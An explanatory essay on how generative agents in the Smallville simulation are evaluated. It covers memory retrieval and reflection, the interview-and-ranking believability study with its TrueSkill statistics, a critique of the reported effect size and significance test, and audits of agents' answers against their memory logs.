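# Interviews and Human Ratings as Tests of Simulated Characters

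## What are generative agents, and what makes one believable?

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions come from a language model that draws on a stored record of the character's experiences. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for the 25 inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the computer game The Sims. Each character starts from a one-paragraph description. After that its behaviour is unscripted, and the program works out where it goes, what it does and what it says to the neighbours it meets. An evaluator can test such a character by interviewing it or by asking people who have watched it what they think of it.

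Klaus Mueller is one of the 25. He is twenty, studies sociology at Oak Hill College and is writing a research paper on gentrification in low-income communities. (Verbs like "studies" are shorthand. Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters and ascribe no real agency to them.)

### From an event to an answer

Klaus's memory stream is a log, in plain sentences, of whatever happens within a set distance of him. Typical entries are "Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification" and a note that a desk at the library is free. Each entry includes the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it. The program also splits a character's opening description into phrases and enters them in the same log as the character's first memories.

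The list of memories soon grows too long to give the model in full. Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the full list can distract a model even when it fits. Park and colleagues tried summarising all the memories. Asked what she was passionate about, the café worker Isabella Rodriguez then talked blandly about collaborations and cleanliness. When the model was given a selection of relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

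The selection works by scoring every entry in the log:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. For importance, the language model is asked to rate how poignant the event is, as a whole number from 1 to 10, when the entry enters the log. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts concern similar things. The program rescales all three measures to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by its weight α (all three weights were 1 in Smallville), and puts as many of the top-scoring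 entries into the model's prompt as fit.

Suppose somebody asks Klaus about his fellow student Maria Lopez. Yesterday's conversation with her might score 0.3 for recency, 0.6 for importance and 1.0 for relevance, 1.9 in all. The free desk he saw a minute ago might score 1.0, 0 and 0.1, which makes 1.1, and the conversation wins. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic is Smallville's.)

After two game days, an untouched memory still has a raw recency of about 0.79, but rescaling gives the stalest entry in the log a 0 regardless of its raw score. Retrieving a memory restarts its recency clock, so an interviewer who begins by asking Klaus about Maria may make him more likely to bring her up ten minutes later, unless the interview runs on a copy of him.

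The 2023 design has stayed in use longer than the model it ran on. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same cycle of perceiving, storing, retrieving, reflecting and planning for agents that host and attend social events, and the simulation library Mesa-LLM credits the 2023 design for its own retrieval scoring. It is unclear how dominant the three-part retrieval score is. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it, while the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls it influential but lists plain similarity search as the most widely adopted baseline. The original score weights its three parts equally, but an adaptation for coding agents in *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) uses weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. *MEMOIR* (2026) criticizes the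 importance term itself because the rating never changes after it is first written, so a remark rated 2 on Monday is still rated 2 on Thursday, even if the whole town is discussing it by then.

Reflection lets Klaus draw conclusions from the entries in his memory log. It runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The program gives the language model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for three high-level questions they could answer. It runs each question through retrieval, then prompts the model for insights and the entries that support them. The program saves each insight, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification," to the log as a new memory with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones.

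Reflections changed Klaus's answer when someone asked him to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using only raw observations, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he saw most often but only in passing. With reflections, he picked Maria, because his log now included the conclusion that they both cared about research.

The last component is planning. Without a plan, the model chooses whatever suits the moment. Klaus, for example, ate lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. The full program therefore outlines the day in five to eight broad parts, breaks those into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and also stores the plan in the memory stream. At each time step, the model decides whether the character should continue with the plan or react to what it has just seen.

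Answering an interview question uses every step of this process. When asked whom he would like to spend time with, Klaus once named Ayesha Khan because they had compared research projects and her work on Shakespeare's language interested him. To produce that answer, the program had to record the conversation in the log and rank it above many routine entries about meals and time at the library, and the model had to draw a sensible conclusion from it. Park and colleagues could therefore use interviews to compare the full program with versions that lacked one part or another.

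An agent's answer doesn't reveal whether its memory failed, or at which step. When asked who Kane Martinez was, Klaus said he wasn't sure and asked to hear more. That reply is correct if the two had never met. If they had, something went wrong in recording or retrieval, yet the reply sounds just as natural. Telling these cases apart requires checking the log.

### Three qualities that come apart

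Klaus's reply about Kane Martinez would satisfy most listeners whether or not it was right, so "a good answer" can mean three different things. Believability is how far an observer accepts a character's behaviour as plausible for such a character. Role fidelity is how closely the agent's words and actions match the particular person or character its designers intended. Consistency is whether its answers and actions agree with one another, with its log and over time. The three usually occur together, but an agent can have any one of them without the others.

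A version of Klaus might tell one visitor, warmly and in detail, about his chemistry degree, and tell the next about his years as a violinist. Each visitor would find him a convincing student, so he has believability but neither of the other two.

Fidelity alone is odder, and the clearest case is an erratic role. A simulated patient with delirium, written to train nurses, might give a different year of birth each time someone asks. This portrays delirium accurately, but a trainee who doesn't know the diagnosis may well think the program is faulty.

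Consistency alone does not make an agent believable. An agent meant to be Klaus, a sociology student, could stand at a desk all day and report every time that it is standing at a desk. Its reports would match the log, but nothing about it would suggest a sociology student, and nobody would take it for a person with a life.

Researchers use the terms "believability" and "consistency" differently. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025), in *Breaking players' expectations*, define believability as the gap between what players expect and what they observe, and use "consistency" for the stable pairing of a game character's looks and behaviour. *Sentipolis* (2026), a system of emotional agents for social simulation, has a believability rubric that covers both naturalness (such as whether the agent repeats others or is too polite) and consistency of personality and values. A low score on this rubric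 could mean stiff dialogue or a shifting character, which need different fixes.

### From cartoons to language models

The idea of a believable character is older than generative agents. The Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, which set out to build interactive drama, brought the term "believable" into computing from the character arts. Bates, who led the project, described its aim in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Entertainment* (1994) as letting users live in dramatic simulated worlds with engaging characters. He and his colleagues had already shown the Woggles, a set of animated creatures with emotions, at an artificial intelligence conference in 1992. They also built Lyotard, a simulated housecat that could come to like or dislike the person playing with it.

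In a 1994 article on emotion in such characters, Bates described a believable character as "one that provides the illusion of life" and so lets the audience suspend disbelief. The character need not be honest or reliable. The phrase came from the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, who had written the standard book on their craft. Loyall's doctoral thesis from the same project, *Believable Agents* (1997), drew on the work of animators, writers and actors to list the requirements for believability: personality, emotion, self-motivation, change, social relationships, consistency of expression, and basic abilities such as doing two things at once.

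Animators date self-motivation in cartoon characters to about 1930. Before then, by their account, characters only reacted to things. Then someone animated a dog that looked into the camera and snorted for no reason, and it came to life. Loyall saw the same effect in visitors to the Oz characters, who became more interested once they realised that much of the behaviour was not a response to them. In Smallville, Klaus's daily plan gives him things to do besides reacting.

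Artists wrote the Woggles' behaviour, whereas a language model generates Klaus's. Loyall's tool, a programming language named Hap, let an artist write a character's behaviour in fine detail. In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999) distrusted systems whose behaviour merely emerges when they run, because they take control away from the artist. Park and colleagues argued that nobody can hand-write behaviour for everything that might happen in an open world, whereas a language model has absorbed a wide range of human behaviour from its training text.

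I think both were right, and the trade has a consequence for testing.

An Oz author could compare a character with what he or she had intended. Nobody planned what Klaus would do on a given afternoon, so an evaluator has to judge him against the opening paragraph, the log, or the opinions of people watching.

### Why the observer decides

The Oz researchers insisted that this last standard defines believability. Mateas held that an agent succeeds if the audience finds it believable, and that the measurements that suit the rest of artificial intelligence (how many problems it solved, how long the robot ran before getting stuck) make no sense for characters.

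A character can be believable without being at all realistic, as Mateas illustrates with Bugs Bunny. Loyall adds the Flying Carpet from Disney's *Aladdin*, which has a personality but no face or limbs, and quotes the animators' view that realistic deer in *Bambi* would have had so little acting potential that nobody would have believed in them. Believable characters don't need to be intelligent either, and making Elmer Fudd smarter would make him a worse character.

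If believability lies in the audience's response, a believability score describes both the character and the audience. *Assessing Believability*, by Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, found no agreed definition of the term and started from the fact that the word implies someone who believes. It then asked "believable for whom?", since experienced players spot a computer-controlled character more easily than novices do. It also separated two beliefs that a single question can easily confuse: that the character is alive, and that a human player is controlling it. A viewer of Smallville need hold neither belief and only has to accept that a student like Klaus might talk that way.

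Accuracy is different again, because it depends on facts the observer may not have. Isabella knew that her neighbour Sam Moore was running for mayor, and in one interview she added that he would make an announcement the next day. Nothing in her log supports this, but it is plausible town gossip, and a listener without the log would have no reason to doubt it. Invented details like this can even raise a character's score, because they sound like memories.

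### Who uses such characters

How much this matters depends on what the character is for. In a game, the player's reaction is almost the whole point, so a judgement of believability measures roughly the right thing. But even in a game, the goal can be to surprise the player. Poivet and colleagues mention the harmless-looking strangers in *Red Dead Redemption 2* who ask for help and then attack. A test that deducted points for every broken expectation would give these characters a lower score for behaving as designed.

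Training requires more than a lifelike agent. Park and colleagues suggest that people could rehearse job interviews or conversations involving conflict with generative agents. But a trainee who practises on a furious customer and finds that the customer gives way at the first apology has learned something false. Smallville's residents were too agreeable, probably because the underlying model had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event that had little to do with her interests. For training, people who know real furious customers should therefore judge how faithfully the agent plays the role.

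Designers use simulated users as prototypes, filling a planned forum with them to see what goes wrong before anyone joins. For this purpose, the simulated users need to show a range of behaviour, including awkward cases, and the problems they reveal need to recur among real users. A hundred charming and believable members could hide the problem the designer was looking for. Park and colleagues would use agents only in the early stages of design, never as a replacement for real participants.

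Agents used in social research have to meet the strictest standard, because they must act like the people they represent as well as sound like them. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025) gives simulated travellers in Toulouse a memory stream, so that past journeys can shape the next choice of transport. To be useful to a transport planner, those choices have to match the choices of people in Toulouse, which only data on real journeys can show. What a model says is a poor guide to what it does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said about how the people they were playing would behave with what the same models did in the role, and found systematic mismatches for both individuals and whole simulated populations. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating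 Thought* (2025) attributes the problem to the lack of any internal structure that ties a belief to its causes and consequences, so an agent may just reword its old answer when a premise changes. A researcher can test for this by changing one fact in the character's world and asking again.

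## What did the first interview study of generative agents find?

After two game days in Smallville, Park and colleagues asked the town's characters 25 questions, then had 100 people rank five sets of answers by believability. The full program ranked first, ahead of three cut-down versions and human writers who answered as the characters. The 2023 study used gpt-3.5-turbo, which newer models overtook long ago, so its numbers are out of date. Later teams have kept the interview format, though, and the numbers are worth re-examining because the most striking one, an effect of "eight standard deviations", rests on a misreading of what the rating system measures.

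### Twenty-five questions

The list has five questions in each of five categories, and Park and colleagues printed Klaus Mueller's answers to all of them.

To test self-knowledge, the interviewer asks the character to introduce itself and describe its occupation, an interest, the people it lives with and a typical weekday. Klaus says he wakes at 7:00, works on his paper at the library, breaks for lunch at Hobbs Cafe and a walk in the park, and returns to the library until about six. To test memory, the interviewer asks who is running in the town's election, whether there was a Valentine's Day party, and who three named people are. Two of the three are chosen at random from residents the character has interacted with, so its log always contains something about them. The third is Kane Martinez, the man Klaus didn't recognize.

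For plans, the interviewer names five times of day and asks what the character will be doing then, or will have just finished doing. Klaus doesn't always answer the question. Asked what he will have just finished at noon, he replies that he will be getting lunch at noon. (Anyone who wants to repeat the study should work from the appendix of the paper, since the main text illustrates this category with a question about 10 am tomorrow that isn't among the 25.)

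The reaction questions ask what the character would do about a burning breakfast, an occupied bathroom, an empty refrigerator, a friend walking by or a fire in the street. For the empty refrigerator, Klaus would start by cleaning his kitchen, because the sink is full of dirty dishes. The reflection questions ask what inspires the character most, whom it would like to spend time with, and what book, birthday present and compliment it would choose for somebody it knows well.

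These categories depend on the program to different degrees. A character with no stored reflections has little basis for saying what Ayesha Khan would like for her birthday, and a character with no plans has to guess where it will be at six. But any competent language model can answer a question about a burning breakfast without any history in Smallville, and Park and colleagues included the reaction questions only as a baseline. If reflection helps mainly with the reflection questions, the other four questions each evaluator saw would have diluted its effect. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they combine all five categories into one rating for each source of answers.

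### Who answered, and who judged

Five sources answered every question, and four of them were versions of the program. The full version could read its character's observations, plans and reflections. One ablation, a version with a part removed, could read observations and plans but not reflections. Another could read only observations. The last could read nothing in the memory stream, which made it roughly equivalent to earlier agents built from language models.

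Each ablated version answered from the log that the full program had gathered over the two days, minus the parts it could not read. Park and colleagues did not run a separate simulation for each version because the simulations would have diverged, and characters with different pasts are hard to compare on the same questions.

For the fifth source of answers, Park and colleagues recruited one crowdworker for each of the 25 characters. Each worker watched a replay of the character's two days, looked through its memory stream, and answered in the character's voice. The first author then checked that each worker's account of a typical weekday was in coherent sentences and sounded like the character. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed, and other workers wrote replacements.

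The 100 evaluators were adults in the United States who spoke fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They earned $15 an hour and spent about half an hour on the task. Seventy-three were men, 25 were women and two were non-binary, and the median age was between 25 and 34. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen character and could open everything in its memory stream. Each then saw one random question from every category, with the answers from all five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable.

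The study had 100 evaluators for 25 characters, an average of four per character. They saw 500 questions in all, but there were 625 combinations of character and question, so at least 125 combinations were never evaluated. The ratings are enough to compare five sources of answers, but far too few to show whether Klaus was more believable than Isabella or which questions the program answered badly.

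Half an hour was also a short time for the evaluators' task. The simulation ran at about one game minute per second, so two days would take 48 minutes to watch, or a little over half an hour without the nights. Evaluators must have seen a faster replay or only part of it, and few can have read much of the log. They probably based their rankings on a general impression of the character and a careful look at the answers.

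### How a ranking becomes a rating

Rankings show the order of the five sources of answers but not how far apart they are, so Park and colleagues used TrueSkill to put the sources on a common scale. Microsoft Research developed TrueSkill to rate and match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, describe it as a generalisation of the Elo chess ratings that can handle any number of competitors at once. Each evaluator's ranking can therefore be treated as the result of one game, with the five sources as players.

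TrueSkill describes each player's skill with a bell curve. The centre, μ, is the current estimate, and the width, σ, is the uncertainty about that estimate. Lee's *TrueSkill*, a Python package that implements the system, starts every player with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.33 by default. A player's performance in any one game varies around their skill with a standard deviation β, by default 4.17, so the better player sometimes loses.

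After each game the program revises its estimates with Bayes' law. For a two-player game, the winner's estimate moves up like this:

$$\mu_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{winner}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{winner}}^2}{c}\, v, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_{\text{winner}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{loser}}^2$$

The loser's estimate moves down by the same rule, with the loser's own σ in the numerator. The factor v is close to zero when a clear favourite wins and grows as the result becomes more surprising. Both σ values shrink because the game gives some information about both players. If two newcomers both start at 25, the winner ends up at 29.4 and the loser at 20.6, and each player's σ drops from 8.33 to 7.17.

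With more than two players, the rating program applies the two-player update between neighbours in the ranking, first against second, then second against third, and so on, and repeats the process. In an eight-player example from Microsoft, a single game raises the winner's rating from 25 to 36.8 and lowers the last-placed player's to 13.2. The size of a victory doesn't affect the ratings, so an evaluator who finds the full program's answers slightly better than the crowdworker's has the same effect as one who finds them far better.

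### What the ratings imply

| Source of answers | What it could read | μ | σ | Pairings the full program would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflection | Observations, plans | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | Replay and the whole memory stream | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
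| No observation, reflection or planning | Nothing in the memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The ratings are from Park and colleagues. The last column follows from them under TrueSkill's default settings, by the formula for the chance that player A beats player B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For the full program against the most reduced version, the gap is 8.68 and the square root is 5.98. Dividing gives 1.45, and Φ(1.45) is about 0.93. So roughly one evaluator in fourteen would have ranked the most reduced version, which had no access to its own past, above the full program. Nearly one in three would have preferred the version without reflection to the full program.

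The percentages assume that Park and colleagues left β at its default, which the paper doesn't confirm. This is a fair guess because the five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting point of 25.

The agents' answers changed with the parts of memory they could use. Without access to her observations, the agent Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. With access, she called him an incredible person who was keen on projects with poetry and artwork. Another agent, Maria Lopez, had talked with Wolfgang Schulz many times and was asked what to get him for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked. With them, she proposed books or software for mathematical music composition. Both examples come from the first author, who helped build the system and coded the answers alone, so they illustrate the gaps in the ratings but don't measure them.

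Removing reflection lowered the score by 3.0 points, removing planning as well lowered it by another 1.2, and removing observations too lowered it by a further 4.4. Park and colleagues conclude that each component contributes critically to believability. The results clearly support this for observation. However, each version lacked everything the previous one lacked plus one more component, so the study measures planning only in a character that already lacks reflection, and there its contribution is small. By the formula above, the version with plans would beat the version without them in 58% of pairings.

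### Eight standard deviations

Park and colleagues also report a Cohen's d of 8.16 between the full program and the most reduced version. They describe this as a difference of eight standard deviations.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. A value of 8.16 would mean that the scores for the two sets of answers barely overlapped. An evaluator would then prefer the reduced version about once in 250 million pairings, whereas the same ratings imply a rate of about one in fourteen.

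The problem with this effect size is that it uses TrueSkill's σ as the standard deviation. In an ordinary effect size, the standard deviation measures how much individual cases differ from one another. TrueSkill's σ measures how uncertain the system is about an average, and it tends to shrink as results come in. Using it in Cohen's formula is like dividing the difference in average height between two groups by the margin of error of those averages. The "effect" would grow as more people were measured, even if the average heights stayed the same. With four times as many evaluators, σ in Smallville would have fallen by up to half and d might have doubled, with the same characters giving the same answers.

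σ also depends on more than the evidence. Microsoft explains that TrueSkill increases σ slightly before each game, because a player may have improved or gotten worse since the last one. This increase, whose size is controlled by a setting, keeps σ from ever reaching zero. That makes sense for people who play *Halo*, but a fixed set of interview answers doesn't change between comparisons.

The paper doesn't show how the figure of 8.16 was calculated, and two standard calculations don't reproduce it. Dividing the gap of 8.68 by the pooled σ of the two versions gives about 12.2, and dividing it by their combined uncertainty (the square root of the sum of the squared σs) gives about 8.6.

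Dividing the gap by β, the spread of single performances, gives the closest equivalent to an ordinary effect size. With the default β, that is 8.68 / 4.17, or about 2.1, which is still very large by the standards of research on people. It agrees with the 93% in the table because both express the same calculation.

### Repeated rankings and the test they need

Park and colleagues tested the raw ranks for statistical significance. A Kruskal-Wallis test across the five sources gave H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001. Dunn tests then compared each pair of sources, with a Holm-Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons. Every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the most reduced version, at the bottom of the table, which showed no significant difference.

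The Kruskal-Wallis test is for independent groups, such as five separate sets of people who each score one source. In Smallville, the same 100 people each ranked all five sources, so the ranks one person gave depended on one another. If an evaluator put the full program first, every other source had to rank lower, and each person's five ranks always added up to 15. The Friedman test is designed for this kind of data. It compares the sources within each person's ranking and then combines the results across people.

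The repair needs only the published number, provided that each evaluator gave one complete ranking with no ties. Let W be the share of all the variation in the ranks that goes with the source of the answers. For n evaluators and k sources,

$$H = (nk-1)\,W, \qquad \chi^2_{\text{Friedman}} = n(k-1)\,W$$

With 100 evaluators and five sources, the Kruskal-Wallis H is 499 times Kendall's W, and the Friedman statistic is 400 times W. The reported H of 150.29 gives a W of about 0.30 and a Friedman statistic of about 120. Kruskal-Wallis was the wrong test and inflated the statistic by about a quarter, but the overall finding holds because 120 is far above the 18.5 needed for significance at the 0.001 level.

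The pairwise results need more caution. Dunn tests share the flaw, but the effect is small: a pair that just reached p = 0.001 would have a corrected p of about 0.003. The comparison between the two middle ablations is stranger. If the version with plans wins 58 of 100 pairings, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Dunn tests use the whole ranking, so they are somewhat more sensitive than a count of wins, but not enough to give p < 0.001 here.

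A smaller β would raise the 58%, but it would also widen every other gap, and the gaps already look too wide. Under the default settings, the ratings imply average ranks of about 1.7, 2.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.1 for the five sources. Rankings with those averages would give an H of nearly 180, while Park and colleagues report 150. If anything, the true win rates are a little closer to even than the table suggests. Publishing how often each source beat each of the others would clear this up. Until then, the interviews are good evidence for observation and reflection and weak evidence for planning.

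### Borrowed memories, amateur actors

Park and colleagues expected their design to understate the differences, because an ablated program run for its own two days would have produced a worse log. They are probably right that the differences would have been larger. Without plans, Klaus eats lunch three times, and an interviewer would have found all three lunches in his memory. But the design also leaves out planning's main function, which is to put the day in order. The version that could not read its plans was still describing a day organized by those plans, which may be why it lost only a little in the rankings.

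The comparison with crowdworkers is the easiest result to overinterpret. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), a news article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, accurately reports that evaluators found the agents' answers more believable than those of "humans who were pretending to be the agents". This does not show that the agents were more believable than people answering about their own lives, because the crowdworkers were playing strangers they knew only from a replay and a log. Park and colleagues say that they wanted a check on basic competence, not a comparison with the best a human could do.

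The crowdworkers' answers were a weak baseline. The workers could read the character's whole memory stream, but their answers did not rank significantly higher than those of a gpt-3.5-turbo character that could read none of it. The other ablations show that knowing the character's past matters to evaluators, so the workers must have made poor use of the memory stream. One in six sets of answers had already failed a simple check on the weekday question. Perhaps the workers wrote short answers or hurried; the published analysis doesn't compare the length or care of the answers. A novelist or an experienced role-player might well have beaten the full program, but the study leaves that open.

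The human baseline also came from only 25 crowdworkers. On average, about four of the 100 evaluators judged each worker's answers, so the number of evaluators makes the baseline look better sampled than it is. A few unusually good or poor writers could noticeably change the crowdworker rating, and neither the TrueSkill ratings nor the significance tests account for this.

The evaluators ranked the characters' interview answers, and the behavior in the replay affected the result only as background. The answers described more sensible behavior than some characters showed in the simulation. Asked about an occupied bathroom, Klaus said he could wait a few more minutes or look for another one. In the simulation, some residents walked into the one-person dorm bathroom while somebody was inside, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. Others entered shops after closing time.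 An evaluator could reasonably rank Klaus's answer highly because it was believable, but the answer wasn't evidence of how Smallville's residents used bathrooms.

The evaluators were also poorly placed to notice when one answer conflicted with another. Klaus told the interviewer that he typically wakes up at 7:00 on weekdays, but when asked what he would be doing at 6 am, he said he would be getting out of bed to finish his morning routine by seven. Each evaluator saw one random question from each category, and so had a 1 in 25 chance of seeing both answers. Evaluators could read the memory stream, but they were told to rank believability, not accuracy.

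### Who has used the questions since

Later researchers adopted the interview more readily than they did the panel of evaluators. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make Smallville cheaper to run, since the original two-day simulation had cost thousands of dollars. Their program stores the actions that carried out an old plan and reuses them when a new plan closely resembles it. It also condenses what a character knows about a conversation partner from about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to about 100. On gpt-3.5-turbo, it used 31% of the original program's tokens in a town of three characters and 43% in the full town of 25.

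To show that cutting costs did not hurt performance, Yu and colleagues reused the original evaluation without its human judges. They asked Klaus the 25 questions, printed his answers and concluded that the cheaper program performed as well as the original. Nobody ranked his answers against other answers. The only believability scores came from GPT-4, which rated samples of activities and dialogue for human likeness and gave the two programs about equal scores.

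Some of the printed answers contradict each other. Klaus says he lives alone in a small apartment near campus, but also that he could ask his roommate how long they will be if the bathroom is occupied. He says the Valentine's Day party was a fun event with lots of treats, but also that at six this evening he will be preparing for the party, which is tomorrow. Three answers attribute a senior thesis on Shakespeare to three different people: Mei Lin, Wolfgang Schulz and Ayesha Khan. In the original town, the thesis is Ayesha's and Mei is a college professor. Yu and colleagues list Kane Martinez among the people Klaus describes correctly, but in the printed interview Klaus says he isn't familiar with him.

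Each of these answers is plausible on its own, and the contradictions appear only when somebody reads the whole interview. The original Klaus also gave two waking times, so the cheaper program didn't introduce the problem. The exercise doesn't set the baseline's answers alongside these or have anybody judge them, so the 25 plausible replies can show that the program works, but not that it works as well as another. Yu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that existing methods fall short of a full assessment and call for a valid way to evaluate believable behaviour.

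Other teams also used interviews but wrote their own questions. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), on low-cost agents for real-time social interaction, interviews characters before and after a simulation to trace changes in their beliefs to what happened in between. The researchers ask each question three times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Park and colleagues report no such repeats, so part of the difference between two sources may be due to chance. However, the *Lyfe Agents* characters update their memories between questions, so an early question can affect a later answer.

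In *Metacognition is all you need?* (2024), the interview comes at the end of a simulated scenario and includes questions such as whether the character accomplished its goal and who it suspects is the murderer. Some of these questions have a right answer, so they are easier to mark than a request for an introduction. Asking a character whether it succeeded is riskier, because a fluent agent can report success even if it failed. *ID-RAG* (2025) limits the interview to identity. A character who is an urban planner answers 13 questions about its career, values and politics, using only its current description of itself.

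Nobody appears to have repeated the full ranking study, with human evaluators and ablations, on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, which runs characters of the same design on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3.2 and several small open-weight models, but does not interview them. Two language models read the complete record of each simulation (ten social events over three simulated days) and score it from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether characters arrive at the right place and time and keep to their roles. The three larger models outscored the untrained small ones on every measure.

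That study also uses a different human baseline. Its annotators steered characters through events as they happened, choosing among the model's suggestions or writing something better. The Smallville crowdworkers only explained a life that the program had already simulated. A person controlling a character has to remember and decide, which is closer to what generative agents are supposed to imitate.

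If the Smallville interviews were rerun today, the full program would very likely still outperform the version with no memory, because even a more capable model can't know whom Klaus had lunch with unless it has a record. The advantage of stored reflections seems less likely to last. In one run, Yu and colleagues counted 740 entries in Isabella's memory, excluding those about idle objects, and a current model can read that many short sentences in a single prompt. The 2023 model needed a conclusion about Maria and her research to be written down beforehand. A stronger model with the whole log in its prompt might reach that conclusion while answering the question.

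## How are a character's answers checked against its stored memories?

The evaluators who ranked Smallville's interview answers judged only how believable they were. Checking whether an answer is true requires a log audit, in which someone searches the character's stored record for the experience behind the answer. Park and colleagues did this for the whole town after a two-day run and found almost no invented memories. Every resident who claimed to know about the mayoral race or the Valentine's Day party had heard about it, and only 6 of 453 answers about knowing other residents had no support in the log. The figures look sound, but they cover only invented memories, which these characters seldom produced, and not other kinds of memory error.

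### Ask, code, search, classify

The check starts with a question that a character can answer only from experience. Park and colleagues asked all 25 characters in their simulated town whether they knew about a party and who was running for mayor. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez knew about the party and only Sam Moore knew about his candidacy, because the researchers had put each fact in one character's starting memories. Any other character who knew must have learned it during the simulation.

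Next, a coder marks each answer as yes or no. Tamara Taylor said she hadn't known about the party and wasn't sure who was running for mayor, so both her answers were marked no. Klaus Mueller's were both marked yes, because he mentioned Isabella's invitation to Hobbs Cafe and had gathered that Sam was interested in becoming mayor.

The auditor then searches the log for the entry that supports each yes answer. For the party and the election, Park and colleagues looked for the specific conversation in which the resident heard the news. This test is stricter than looking for any mention of the party. The memory stream also holds plans and reflections, which a language model wrote, and Klaus's plan to attend a party doesn't show that anybody invited him.

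The last step is to classify any answers that don't match the character's stored memories. The town-wide audit had only two categories for a yes answer, supported and hallucinated.

### How far news and acquaintance spread

By the end of the second day, eight residents (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew about Isabella's party. The auditors found a conversation behind every one of these claims. (Only five of the twelve residents Isabella had invited came, but that concerns what they did, not what they remembered.)

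To measure relationships, the interviewer asked every resident "Do you know of...?" about every other resident, once at the start and once at the end. Two residents counted as connected if each knew of the other. Park and colleagues summarised the answers as a network density:

$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here |V| is the number of residents and |E| is the number of connected pairs. Twenty-five residents can form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, so the density is the share of those pairs that are connected. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 connected pairs to about 222. The average resident had four mutual acquaintances at the start and almost eighteen at the end.

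Two characters can count as having a relationship without ever having met. John Lin's opening description says he knows of two neighbours, Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz, whom he has never met. If they also know of him, they already count as connected to him. Some of the 222 pairs may therefore have only heard each other's names.

Park and colleagues don't explain where the figure of 453 answers comes from. Each of the 25 residents answered a question about 24 others, which makes 600 answers per round. The density strongly suggests that 453 is the number of yeses in the final round. Each connected pair requires two yeses, so 222 pairs require 444, which leaves about nine from residents who knew of somebody who didn't know of them. On this reading, the other 147 answers were noes, which nobody checked.

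### Four errors that would pass the audit

The memory errors that Park and colleagues describe from their believability interviews fall into four types. The table shows what would have happened if the same answers had come up in the town-wide audit.

| Type of error | What the log contained | What the character answered | Outcome in a yes/no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam was running | He hadn't been following the election closely | Coded no, never checked |
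| Partial recall | Tom Moreno had heard about the party and planned to discuss the election there | He wasn't sure there was a party, but he knew what he had to discuss at it | Probably coded no, never checked |
| Embellishment | Isabella knew that Sam was running | Sam would make an announcement the next day | Coded yes, supported |
| Leakage of general knowledge | Yuriko Yamamoto had a neighbour called Adam Smith | He was an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations* | Coded yes, supported |

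None of the four answers would have counted as a hallucination. The auditors checked only yes answers, which would have excluded Rajiv's and Tom's. Isabella's and Yuriko's would have passed because their central claims were true, and the auditors checked whether a resident knew about something, not every detail that came with it. The check would catch only outright fabrication, a claim to know a person or event that appears nowhere in the log. Park and colleagues had noticed in the interviews that this was rare, and that characters with a gap in their memory usually admitted it.

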